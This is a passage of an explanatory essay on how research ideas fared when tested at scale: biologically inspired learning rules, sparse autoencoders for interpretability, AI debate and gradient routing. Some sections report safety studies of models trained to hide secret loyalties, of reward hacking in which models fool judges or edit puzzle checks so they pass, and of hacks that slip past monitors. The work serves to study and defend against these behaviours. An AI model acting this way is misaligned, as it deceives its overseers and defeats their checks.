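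Researchers have proposed several rules that avoid one or both problems. *Feedback alignment* gives the return path fixed random weights, and during training the forward weights adjust until these random signals become useful. *Target propagation* replaces most of the error signals with a target for each layer. A second set of connections learns to run each layer in reverse and estimates what the layer below should have done to produce the right answer. Each layer then adjusts to bring its output closer to its target. Yann LeCun described an early form in the 1980s, and a stronger version, difference target propagation, followed in 2015.

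By 2018, researchers had tried such rules on MNIST and, in one study of difference target propagation, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories. Bartunov, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues (2018) then tested the rules on ImageNet in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*. They chose network designs by hand to suit difference target propagation, trained the same designs with the other rules, and tuned each rule separately by trying 60 random combinations of settings.

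On MNIST, every version of target propagation was slightly worse than backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 the gaps were larger, although the best version roughly matched backpropagation in a fully connected network. On ImageNet, target propagation was far worse than backpropagation.

| Learning rule | Wrong on first guess | Wrong on all five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Target propagation, without any backpropagation | 99.3% | 97.2% |
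| Difference target propagation | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Backpropagation, same network | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | 63.9% | 40.2% |

Brains can't make thousands of neurons share exactly the same weights, so Bartunov and colleagues gave up convolution for this test and let every position in the image have its own filter. This takes so much memory and computation that they also had to make the layers narrower. As a result, even the network trained with backpropagation did poorly. On 49.1% of photographs, none of its five guesses was right, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet six years earlier. The brain-like rules therefore failed on a network that was hard to train in any case, but that difficulty can't explain the gap between them and backpropagation, which is much too large.

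Bartunov and colleagues wrote that it would be premature to conclude that target propagation cannot work on ImageNet. Deeper networks may need more careful tuning, and researchers had spent years finding designs and settings that suit backpropagation. The poor results may also have come from how little information the correct answer contains when a network sorts images into a few categories. This gives target propagation little information for estimating what the layer below should have produced. On CIFAR-10, adding 512 extra outputs that carried more detail about each image greatly improved the version without backpropagation.

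Their caution was justified within months, when *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) showed that another rule, sign-symmetry, came close to backpropagation on ImageNet. Under this rule, each return connection matches the sign of the forward weight but not its size. In 2019 Akrout and colleagues let the return connections learn suitable weights during training, and their networks also nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet.

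These results suggest that the problem of matching weights can be solved at this scale, but they don't simply reverse the 2018 failure. Both groups used standard convolutional networks, with the shared weights that Bartunov and colleagues had deliberately excluded, and both still sent error signals along a separate path. Their rules worked because they more closely approximated backpropagation. That is encouraging for neuroscientists who think the brain may do something similar, but it gives engineers no reason to switch from backpropagation.

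Results on language models were less encouraging. In 2020, Launay and colleagues trained several modern kinds of network with direct feedback alignment, which sends the final error straight to every layer. It came close to backpropagation on some tasks but fell further short on Transformers. In 2022, Filipovich and colleagues fitted scaling curves for Transformers trained with each method and found no model size at which the computation saved made up for the worse loss.

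New learning rules still tend to be tested first on small tasks. In 2022 Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass, and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In 2025 Innocenti and colleagues used predictive coding, another brain-inspired method, to train networks of up to 128 layers. Predictive coding had struggled with deep networks, so this was real progress on depth, but the tasks were still simple image classification.

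### Warning signs

Some signs of trouble were visible at the time in each case.

| | SHRDLU and microworlds | Cyc | Brain-like learning rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks that suit the method** | Yes. Winograd prepared the dialogue line by line. | Partly. The products were narrow, but the declared goal was hard. | Yes. Most tests used digits or small pictures. |
| **No outside baseline** | Yes. Nobody gave the program to ordinary users. | Largely. The inference engine was proprietary, so outsiders could not easily test it. | No. Researchers compared the rules with backpropagation. |
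| **A date for success that moved** | Yes. "Within a generation" gave way to one of science's hardest problems. | Yes. The ten-year deadline passed and the work went on. | No. Nobody had promised a date. |
| **Growing effort for each gain** | Probably. Each new subject needed its own hand-written knowledge. | Probably. Spending grew, but no common measure of the gains exists. | Unclear. The 2018 tests needed special designs and were sensitive to settings. |

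Choosing easy tasks is weak evidence that an idea will fail, because successful ideas, such as LeCun's digit reader, often start that way too. A missed deadline doesn't prove much either, since researchers are often too optimistic about ideas that eventually work. It is more worrying when researchers miss a deadline and don't change their approach, as with Cyc, where people kept writing statements by hand after the ten-year deadline had passed.

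The lack of an outside baseline looks like the most serious of the four. The brain-like rules had a strong baseline from the start, and a single study that repeated the comparison on ImageNet showed how far behind they were. Other researchers had a score to beat within months. Cyc had no agreed score of this kind, so its staff could add millions of statements without anyone knowing how much closer this brought them to a program that learns by reading.

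Three cases can't show how much weight each sign deserves or how often such ideas fail. They are also a poor sample of ideas that spent years in small settings, because they are well known for having disappointed people. To estimate the failure rate, someone would have to list the projects that started in a given year, record the warning signs before the outcomes were known, and follow every project, including the forgotten ones.

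## Did interpretability researchers give up on sparse autoencoders too soon?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are tools for finding the concepts a language model uses internally. Unlike Cyc's staff, researchers working on SAEs had several measures of progress, and they kept improving their scores. But for a long time they didn't know whether SAEs with better scores were more useful. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team that had spent most of 2024 on SAEs announced that it would put less effort into them, partly because a much simpler method detected harmful requests better than SAEs did.

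Later evidence mostly supports DeepMind's decision, although some researchers thought the team had run the wrong test. The team's bigger mistake was probably waiting so long to run a test of this kind.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. A single neuron, which produces one of these numbers, often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called *superposition*, is that the model has more concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons.

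Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and three concepts. It could represent France as (1, 0), legal language as (−0.5, 0.87) and sarcasm as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes with all three concepts, so it has no single meaning, but the pair of numbers still identifies any concept that occurs alone. If legal language and sarcasm occur together, their sum is (−1, 0), which looks like neither. The arrangement therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once.

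An SAE is a small network that tries to undo this packing. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list of component strengths, most of which are zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each component a direction and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activation. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the rebuilt one, the zs are the component strengths, and λ sets the penalty for using many components. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 components for activations of 2,304 numbers. Researchers then look at the passages that activate a component most strongly and try to describe what they have in common.

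SAEs appeal to safety researchers because nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for. If a model had a concept of deceiving its user, an SAE might reveal it to someone who had never thought to check. Some researchers hoped for "enumerative safety", which means listing everything a model represents and checking the list for anything dangerous.

### From toy models to Claude

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that very small networks use superposition, for example by fitting five features into two dimensions. In 2023 another Anthropic group trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model and split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 components, including ones for DNA sequences and legal terms.

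By the middle of 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. The largest SAE for Claude had 34 million components. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when Anthropic strongly amplified it, Claude claimed to be the bridge. That same year, DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

SAEs therefore moved quickly from toy settings to production models, in about two years. But a test at scale needs a realistic task as well as a large model. Most studies measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of components, and how understandable those components looked. Rebuilding an activation isn't useful in itself, because researchers already have the original.

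### DeepMind's test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some useful task easier. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data.

The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. Like Rosenblatt's perceptron, it compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The SAE version was a similar classifier limited to a few SAE components. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts because it had more information. They thought the SAE version might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because relying on a few meaningful concepts should make it less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

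The test used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (instructions meant to trick a model into complying) to some harmful prompts and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as listing synonyms.

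The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 means that it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A classifier using a single SAE component could not fit the training set. With about 20 components, it fitted the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected an advantage.

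The team considered whether poor implementation explained the poor results. The original Gemma Scope SAEs had not learned from the chat model's own replies, so they might have missed concepts that matter in conversations. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well as the extra training.

In another experiment, the team trained a linear probe on activations reconstructed by the original SAEs. It scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the real activations on new prompts of the familiar kind, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had discarded information that mattered more on the unfamiliar prompts.

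This still doesn't establish why the SAE classifiers did worse. The team suggested that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have trouble. The SAEs may instead have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training could fix. The accidental patterns might also have had their own SAE components, which a classifier could use even when restricted to a few components.

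### Kantamneni's 113 datasets

A poor result on one task is weak evidence against a general-purpose tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE classifiers on 113 datasets, including one about whether a news headline had appeared on the front page. They chose conditions in which ordinary probes should struggle: few examples, very uneven categories, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

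They also tested whether SAEs would help a practitioner who already had other methods. From a set of ordinary methods, they picked the one that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. Then they added SAE classifiers to the set and did the same again. If SAEs were useful, the test results should have improved, but they didn't improve consistently in any of the four conditions.

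Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win and that promising results had misled them several times. With very noisy labels, SAEs seemed to be ahead until the researchers had to choose a method without seeing the test scores. Combining information from every word in a text raised the share of datasets on which SAEs won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline was still using only the last word. When the baseline could also use the whole text, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%.

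SAEs also helped the researchers find problems in the datasets. One component picked out ungrammatical sentences that a dataset had labelled as grammatical. Others showed that the AI texts in a dataset for telling AI writing from human writing ended with a full stop more often than the human texts did. Ordinary probes eventually exposed the same problems, but the SAEs made them much easier to notice. This is a benefit, though a smaller one than researchers had hoped for.

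The study also bears on whether SAEs needed more development. Newer designs reconstructed activations better than older ones, but Kantamneni and Engels found no statistically significant improvement in how well classifiers worked. The case for waiting would have been stronger if newer designs had been closing the gap.

Two members of the DeepMind team also worked on this study, so the two results aren't fully independent. But other groups had similar trouble using SAEs to steer a model's behaviour or remove dangerous knowledge from it. Apollo Research also found that linear probes beat SAE classifiers at detecting deception.

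### Why DeepMind changed its priorities

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result alone would not have made them change direction, and that the overall pattern worried them more. They reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, researchers should have had less trouble finding important tasks on which SAEs beat simple methods. Most of the successes with proper baselines were in narrow or artificial settings. SAEs also had known defects, such as feature absorption, in which a component for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific component partly represents that concept instead.

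The team thought the field was investing too much in SAEs, but did not tell everyone to stop working on them. They expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating strange behaviour, and had used one to discover that, among their training prompts, only the harmless ones contained questions. They thought further work should address specific defects rather than pursue small improvements in reconstruction. They said they might return to SAEs if somebody solved some of the main problems, and admitted that it is extremely hard to tell fixable flaws from fundamental ones.

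By December 2025 the team was more critical of its earlier work. It judged that applying SAEs to frontier models had passed a basic test, since nothing broke, but had not shown that SAEs were useful. Better reconstruction scores did not show this either, because nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be for any practical purpose. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was mostly trying to improve these scores.

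Nanda said the team learned more once it switched to proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. These showed that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, while linear probes and other simple tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. (The team also began to review exploratory work after about two weeks, a practice that critics thought would discourage breakthroughs.)

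### Was it a fair test?

The comparison favoured the linear probe in at least one way. The team used SAEs to find accidental patterns in the training data and removed them before training either classifier. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned those patterns and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought they could have found the patterns without SAEs. Running both methods on the uncleaned data would have shown how much the cleaning affected the comparison.

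The baseline was also so good that SAEs had almost no room to beat it, which makes the test a poor way to look for an advantage. But the team would have been satisfied if the SAE classifier had come close, and it didn't. Kantamneni's harder conditions left more room for improvement, and SAEs still brought no consistent gain.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, raised the more basic objection that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better. He thought the experiment tested a general claim about classifiers, that they work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He also thought researchers had chosen their practical tasks badly, because there is little reason to expect interpretability to help somebody who has plenty of labelled examples of harmful prompts.

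A commenter also argued that the concept the model uses may differ slightly from the one the data's labellers had in mind, so an SAE could find the model's concept correctly and still do worse than a probe trained on human labels. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would be a fairer test of whether SAEs have found the concepts the model uses.

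Marks preferred tasks where suitable labels are hard to get. In earlier work, he and his colleagues studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had wrongly learned to rely on gender. They used SAE components to remove the influence of gender without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, which made him less confident that the method would work in more complicated cases.

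A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a useful task, so SAEs' poor performance on it counts against them whatever the reason. The failed test is weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, but good evidence that they are the wrong tool for detecting harmful intent. Marks had never expected SAEs to give a complete account of a model's concepts, and he agreed that people who had hoped for one probably had a lot to reconsider.

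### Ambitious interpretability and tiny models

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) against moving the field towards quick practical results. He wants researchers to keep trying to understand neural networks completely, even though this may be impossible. He compares simpler methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives small and sometimes misleading clues, whereas a proper debugger can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects deep understanding to remain useful when future systems differ from current ones.

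Gao's main example uses new models instead of SAEs. His team trains these models so that most of their connections are zero, which makes them easier to understand. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of an ordinary model. Gao says his team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because his team builds models to be understandable, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one.

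He also accepts that this method cannot scale to frontier models, but he thinks it can lead to methods that can. If researchers fully understood a model like GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, they might find patterns that recur in larger models and use them to build a more efficient method for GPT-2.

This could well be true, but it makes the research hard to prove wrong, since failure on a large model no longer counts against it. To test Gao's claim, researchers would need to measure whether understanding one model makes the next one easier to explain to the same standard. Gao proposes demanding measures of progress, such as replacing a model's activations with predictions based on the researchers' explanations and checking whether the model still works. He says every existing method scores zero on the strongest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

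A commenter doubted that the goal of ambitious interpretability makes sense, since a large model contains far more detail than any person can hold in mind. The commenter also asked how it differs from practical interpretability if a rough understanding is enough. One difference is that Gao would spend years on models nobody uses, hoping this leads to better methods later.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, works on even smaller models. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC thinks ambitious researchers have focused too much on partly understanding enormous models rather than fully understanding slightly complicated ones. On this view, researchers applied interpretability to production models too early.

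ARC has a strict standard for explaining a network. Researchers must use the network's weights to estimate its accuracy at least as well as they could by running it on random examples with the same amount of computation. One family of networks has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Network's accuracy | What ARC understands |
|---|---|---|---|
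| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | All of it |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less all of it |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Some of it, including roughly what 5 of the 16 inner units compute |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the possible inputs into a few regions and worked out what the network does in each. From this, ARC predicted about one error in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Running the network on examples would have taken tens of thousands of tries to be as precise. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the method soon becomes impractical. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on the 432-parameter network, and Gemma 2 9B has about 20 million times as many parameters.

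AlgZoo is deliberately a toy setting, but unlike Cyc it has a clear baseline that ARC's explanations can fail to beat. Large language models can easily do these tasks, so we can reasonably expect a method for fully understanding such models to handle AlgZoo too. Success on AlgZoo would be much weaker evidence that the method works on a large model. ARC regards this hand analysis as a warm-up for automatic methods that could scale, which would still need to be tested on larger models.

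### New evidence in 2026

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 features. Some features were much more common than others, as seems true in real models. All four SAE designs captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

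The SAEs found few features other than the most common ones. This is a problem for safety research, because the concepts people most want to find, such as a plan to deceive, may be rare. The result also confirms that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well while decomposing them poorly.

Some of this may be fixable. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while another design recovered only three. But TopK uses a fixed number of components for each activation, and nobody knows the correct number for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes another synthetic experiment in which raising this number from 20 to 50 reduced TopK's recovery from 98.4% to 23.4%.

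Korznikov and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on real language models with versions that had partly random components. The strongest of these baselines started each component in a random direction and limited how far training could move it. It did almost as well as a normal SAE on several standard measures. In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 for how understandable their components were, and normal SAEs scored 0.90. When components were used to change specific facts in a model's answers, the baselines scored 0.73 and normal SAEs scored 0.72.

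This is less damaging than it sounds, because the strongest baseline was far from purely random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to about 37 degrees. A random direction that turns this far towards a real feature can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with it, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These components could therefore still learn a lot in training. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, one SAE's reconstruction score fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another's editing score fell from roughly 0.73 to about 0.6. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs, and this seems right.

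In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the use that DeepMind still considered promising, which was finding things nobody had thought to look for. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to users, and to avoid admitting them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

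The agent may be partly responsible for the poor result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools sometimes revealed useful evidence that the agent ignored or failed to interpret, so a human expert might have learned more from the same SAE. The agent also saw only the components that responded to 50 general-purpose prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour limited to special situations. But another tool that read the model's activations on 50 general-purpose prompts did help with some models, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't fully explain the result.

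These were also behaviours that researchers had implanted, whereas a problem in a real model may have developed gradually and have different internal signs. Success in auditing a deployed model would be better evidence for SAEs than failure on this benchmark is against them, provided investigators also tried simpler tools. Trying simpler tools matters because, in an earlier exercise, researchers used SAEs to help uncover a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model, but Marks reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative.

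By October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues had reviewed 138 studies and reached a conclusion close to DeepMind's. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when researchers already know the target, and trying simple directions in the activations before using an SAE to control a model's output. In one benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, simple directions scored 84.5 and an SAE version scored 42.3, although the two methods acted on different layers. They find SAEs more attractive when researchers want to discover unknown concepts or use the same set of components for many questions.

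### Was it too soon?

Interpretability researchers probably did not give up on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) too soon. DeepMind had results from several kinds of task and evidence that newer designs were not helping. One failed classification task would not have been enough reason to give up. Research on SAEs also continued after DeepMind reduced its own effort, since other groups kept publishing and DeepMind had already released its SAEs for anyone to use. If every group had stopped in March 2025, the decision would be harder to defend, because nobody could say which of the flaws were fundamental.

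The stronger criticism is of what researchers did in 2024. Linear probes had long been familiar and took little compute, so researchers could have compared SAEs with them as soon as they had SAEs for capable models. Instead, much of the field competed to improve reconstruction, and researchers learned little from this about whether SAEs would help anyone. This work prolonged the idea's incubation, even though the size of the models made it look like a test at scale.

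DeepMind's decision could still prove premature. Simple methods such as talking to a model or reading its answers work well in many investigations today, but they may become less reliable if models get better at hiding what they are doing. A method that reads a model's internal concepts would then be much more valuable, even if it performs worse than simple baselines now. To justify returning to SAEs on a large scale, a new version would need to find rare concepts as well as common ones, and expose hidden behaviour that investigators miss with simpler tools.

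## What happened when other alignment ideas were tried on larger models?

Sparse autoencoders disappointed many researchers, but five other alignment ideas have had mixed results when tested on much larger models than the ones they started on. Gradient routing has kept working so far, debate has worked with restrictions, and steering vectors performed worse than a simpler method. Training on stories about well-behaved AI had little effect on realistic tasks. Methods invented by AI agents failed in one trial on a production model and did well in another.

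### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers hoped lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used MNIST digits, and the judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Two programs that saw the whole image claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels to support their claims. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. But the experiment left out much of what makes debate difficult, because the debaters couldn't fake a pixel, while someone arguing in words can invent evidence.

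OpenAI then had people debate each other, and by 2020 this had exposed the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and nobody can tell which. A judge who has time to check one step at random will find the mistake only 1% of the time. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false and can say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

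Theorists have since designed versions of debate whose rules reduce this problem, including one called prover-estimator debate. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the guarantees for prover-estimator debate hold only on average and assume a weaker kind of equilibrium between the debaters than earlier proofs did.

Early tests of debate with longer texts gave mixed results. In 2022, debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, debates between skilled people did help, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In 2024, one group reported clear gains from language-model debates when the judge couldn't see the passage, while another found weaker effects when nothing was hidden from the judge. Debaters who quote a hidden passage give the judge new evidence, which may explain much of the first group's gains.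 Those gains don't show that debaters help a judge check reasoning the judge can already see.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the harder case, where a weaker model judged whether a strong model's solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle was correct. The strong model argued for its solution unopposed in the baseline, while in the debate a critic could agree or disagree. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

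| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, within chance |

A larger debating model was not enough to make debate help, since two models of about 120 billion parameters gave very different results. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two failures. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. The gain for the larger Qwen model fell to 7.3 points with a simpler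 prompt. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the gain came from a single critique.

These models had not been trained to debate. The original proposal was to train models through debate, which is riskier because a model can learn to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

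When the judge alone decided the reward, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In debate, where a critic argued against each solution, the judge's reliability stayed roughly steady for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers.

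Two percentage points is a modest gain, and Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks without known answers, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop there.

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Limiting objections to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but it also stops a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training, and they want less restrictive ways to balance the debate.

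Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues, which used a smaller model and easier problems. Accuracy also rose in this study, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with invalid objections. Kenton's team thinks the problems were too easy, because the model could already solve most of them before training. That is plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

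Debate partly had to wait for capable models, because a critic has to be able to find mistakes, and GPT-4 in 2023 apparently wasn't good enough at this to help a judge. But researchers discovered obfuscated arguments without capable models, by having people play the debaters. This was probably the most useful early work on debate, since it found a problem with the rules that better debaters would not remove and that the digit experiment couldn't have shown.

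The evidence is also limited to tasks with answers that researchers can check, whereas debate is meant for tasks where they can't. It also isn't clear that AI judges are good substitutes for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested both on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate made human judges more accurate, but its effects on weaker language models ranged from significant improvements to declines, and in most settings the models didn't improve as people did. Tests with AI judges may therefore underestimate how much debate would help people.

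### Gradient routing

Gradient routing confines what a network learns from each kind of data to chosen parts of the network, so researchers can later delete a part and remove most of what it learned. In the first MNIST experiment, its inventors trained one half of a network's internal representation on the digits 0 to 4 and the other half on 5 to 9. In 2024 they extended it to small language models and to a 273,000-parameter model that moved around a grid of 25 squares.

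In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing to train language models from scratch. They added a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on virology texts always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the shared part of the network. A developer could give the full model to a trusted laboratory and delete the virology module for everyone else.

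The usual way to get this result is to filter the virology texts out of the training data, which requires a separate training run for each version of the model. A single run with gradient routing came close to the results of five filtered models.

Roland and colleagues measured how much knowledge of a deleted subject remained in a model by estimating what fraction of its training an ordinary model would need to do equally well on that subject. A score of 0.60 means it would need 60% of its training, so lower is better. When only half the training texts had subject labels, gradient routing scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. Filtering can't remove unlabelled texts. With gradient routing, the virology module seems to absorb much of the unlabelled virology because it has already begun to specialise in the subject, although Roland and colleagues have not confirmed this directly.

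They then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, deleting a module removed more of the model's knowledge of that module's subject, while performance on the remaining subjects stayed close to normal. They suggest that a small model's progress on virology texts comes mostly from learning ordinary English, which it can also learn from other texts, while a larger model learns more virology, so deleting the module removes more. If so, tests on small models understate how well the method works.

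This evidence is encouraging but has gaps. There was only one run at each size from 2 billion parameters up, and one result at 5 billion did not fit the trend. A simpler method, which trains a small add-on for each subject after the main training, did about as well when all the texts had labels, but gradient routing did better when labels were missing or several modules were active together. Nobody has tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

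*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applied the idea to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. Developers can use a monitor to spot hacks and penalise them, but the model may then learn hacks that the monitor misses.

Ward and colleagues instead gave the model two sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to delete. When the monitor flagged an answer, they used it to update only the second set. The monitor never changed the reward, so fooling it could not increase the model's reward.

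The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using arithmetic puzzles. The model returned both an answer and the program that checked it. The monitor could recognise only the trick of replacing that program with one that always passes. A model trained with penalties stopped using this trick, but on about 26% of the puzzles it removed one of the puzzle's rules from the check instead. With gradient routing, up to 38% of answers used the first trick before the researchers deleted the second set of parameters. After the deletion, almost none contained a hack of any kind, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training. When both sets learned from everything, deleting one still left hacks in about 22% of answers, so the improvement depended on the routing.

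The largest test, on a 32-billion-parameter model, was less conclusive. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model on records of programming tasks, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of those hacks. When a prompt told it to cheat, the model trained with routing cheated on none of 99 new tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered records cheated on about 30%. Without such a prompt, most of the methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, so routing could improve little. The version without routing also solved more tasks correctly. Each method had only one training run.

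Gradient routing can also delete useful skills. In six toy environments, Ward and colleagues found that they usually had to switch off the second set of parameters for part of training. Otherwise, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below its starting level in a third. Their monitors were simple rules with known blind spots, and they chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail. The next useful test would be on a larger model with the kind of monitor a company uses.

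Of the five ideas, gradient routing has the best record so far of transferring to larger models. Alex Cloud, one of its inventors, worked on both 2026 papers, so a test by an independent group would add a lot of evidence.

### Steering vectors in Gemini

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. BiDPO is a method for training the vector so that adding it makes good answers more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely. The vector is far smaller than even the smallest add-ons developers normally use for fine-tuning, and in early tests, training it took very little data.

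BiDPO raised the score of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, by about 15 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A Google DeepMind team then tried it on Gemini 1.5, a production model. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja reported that the result was "largely negative".

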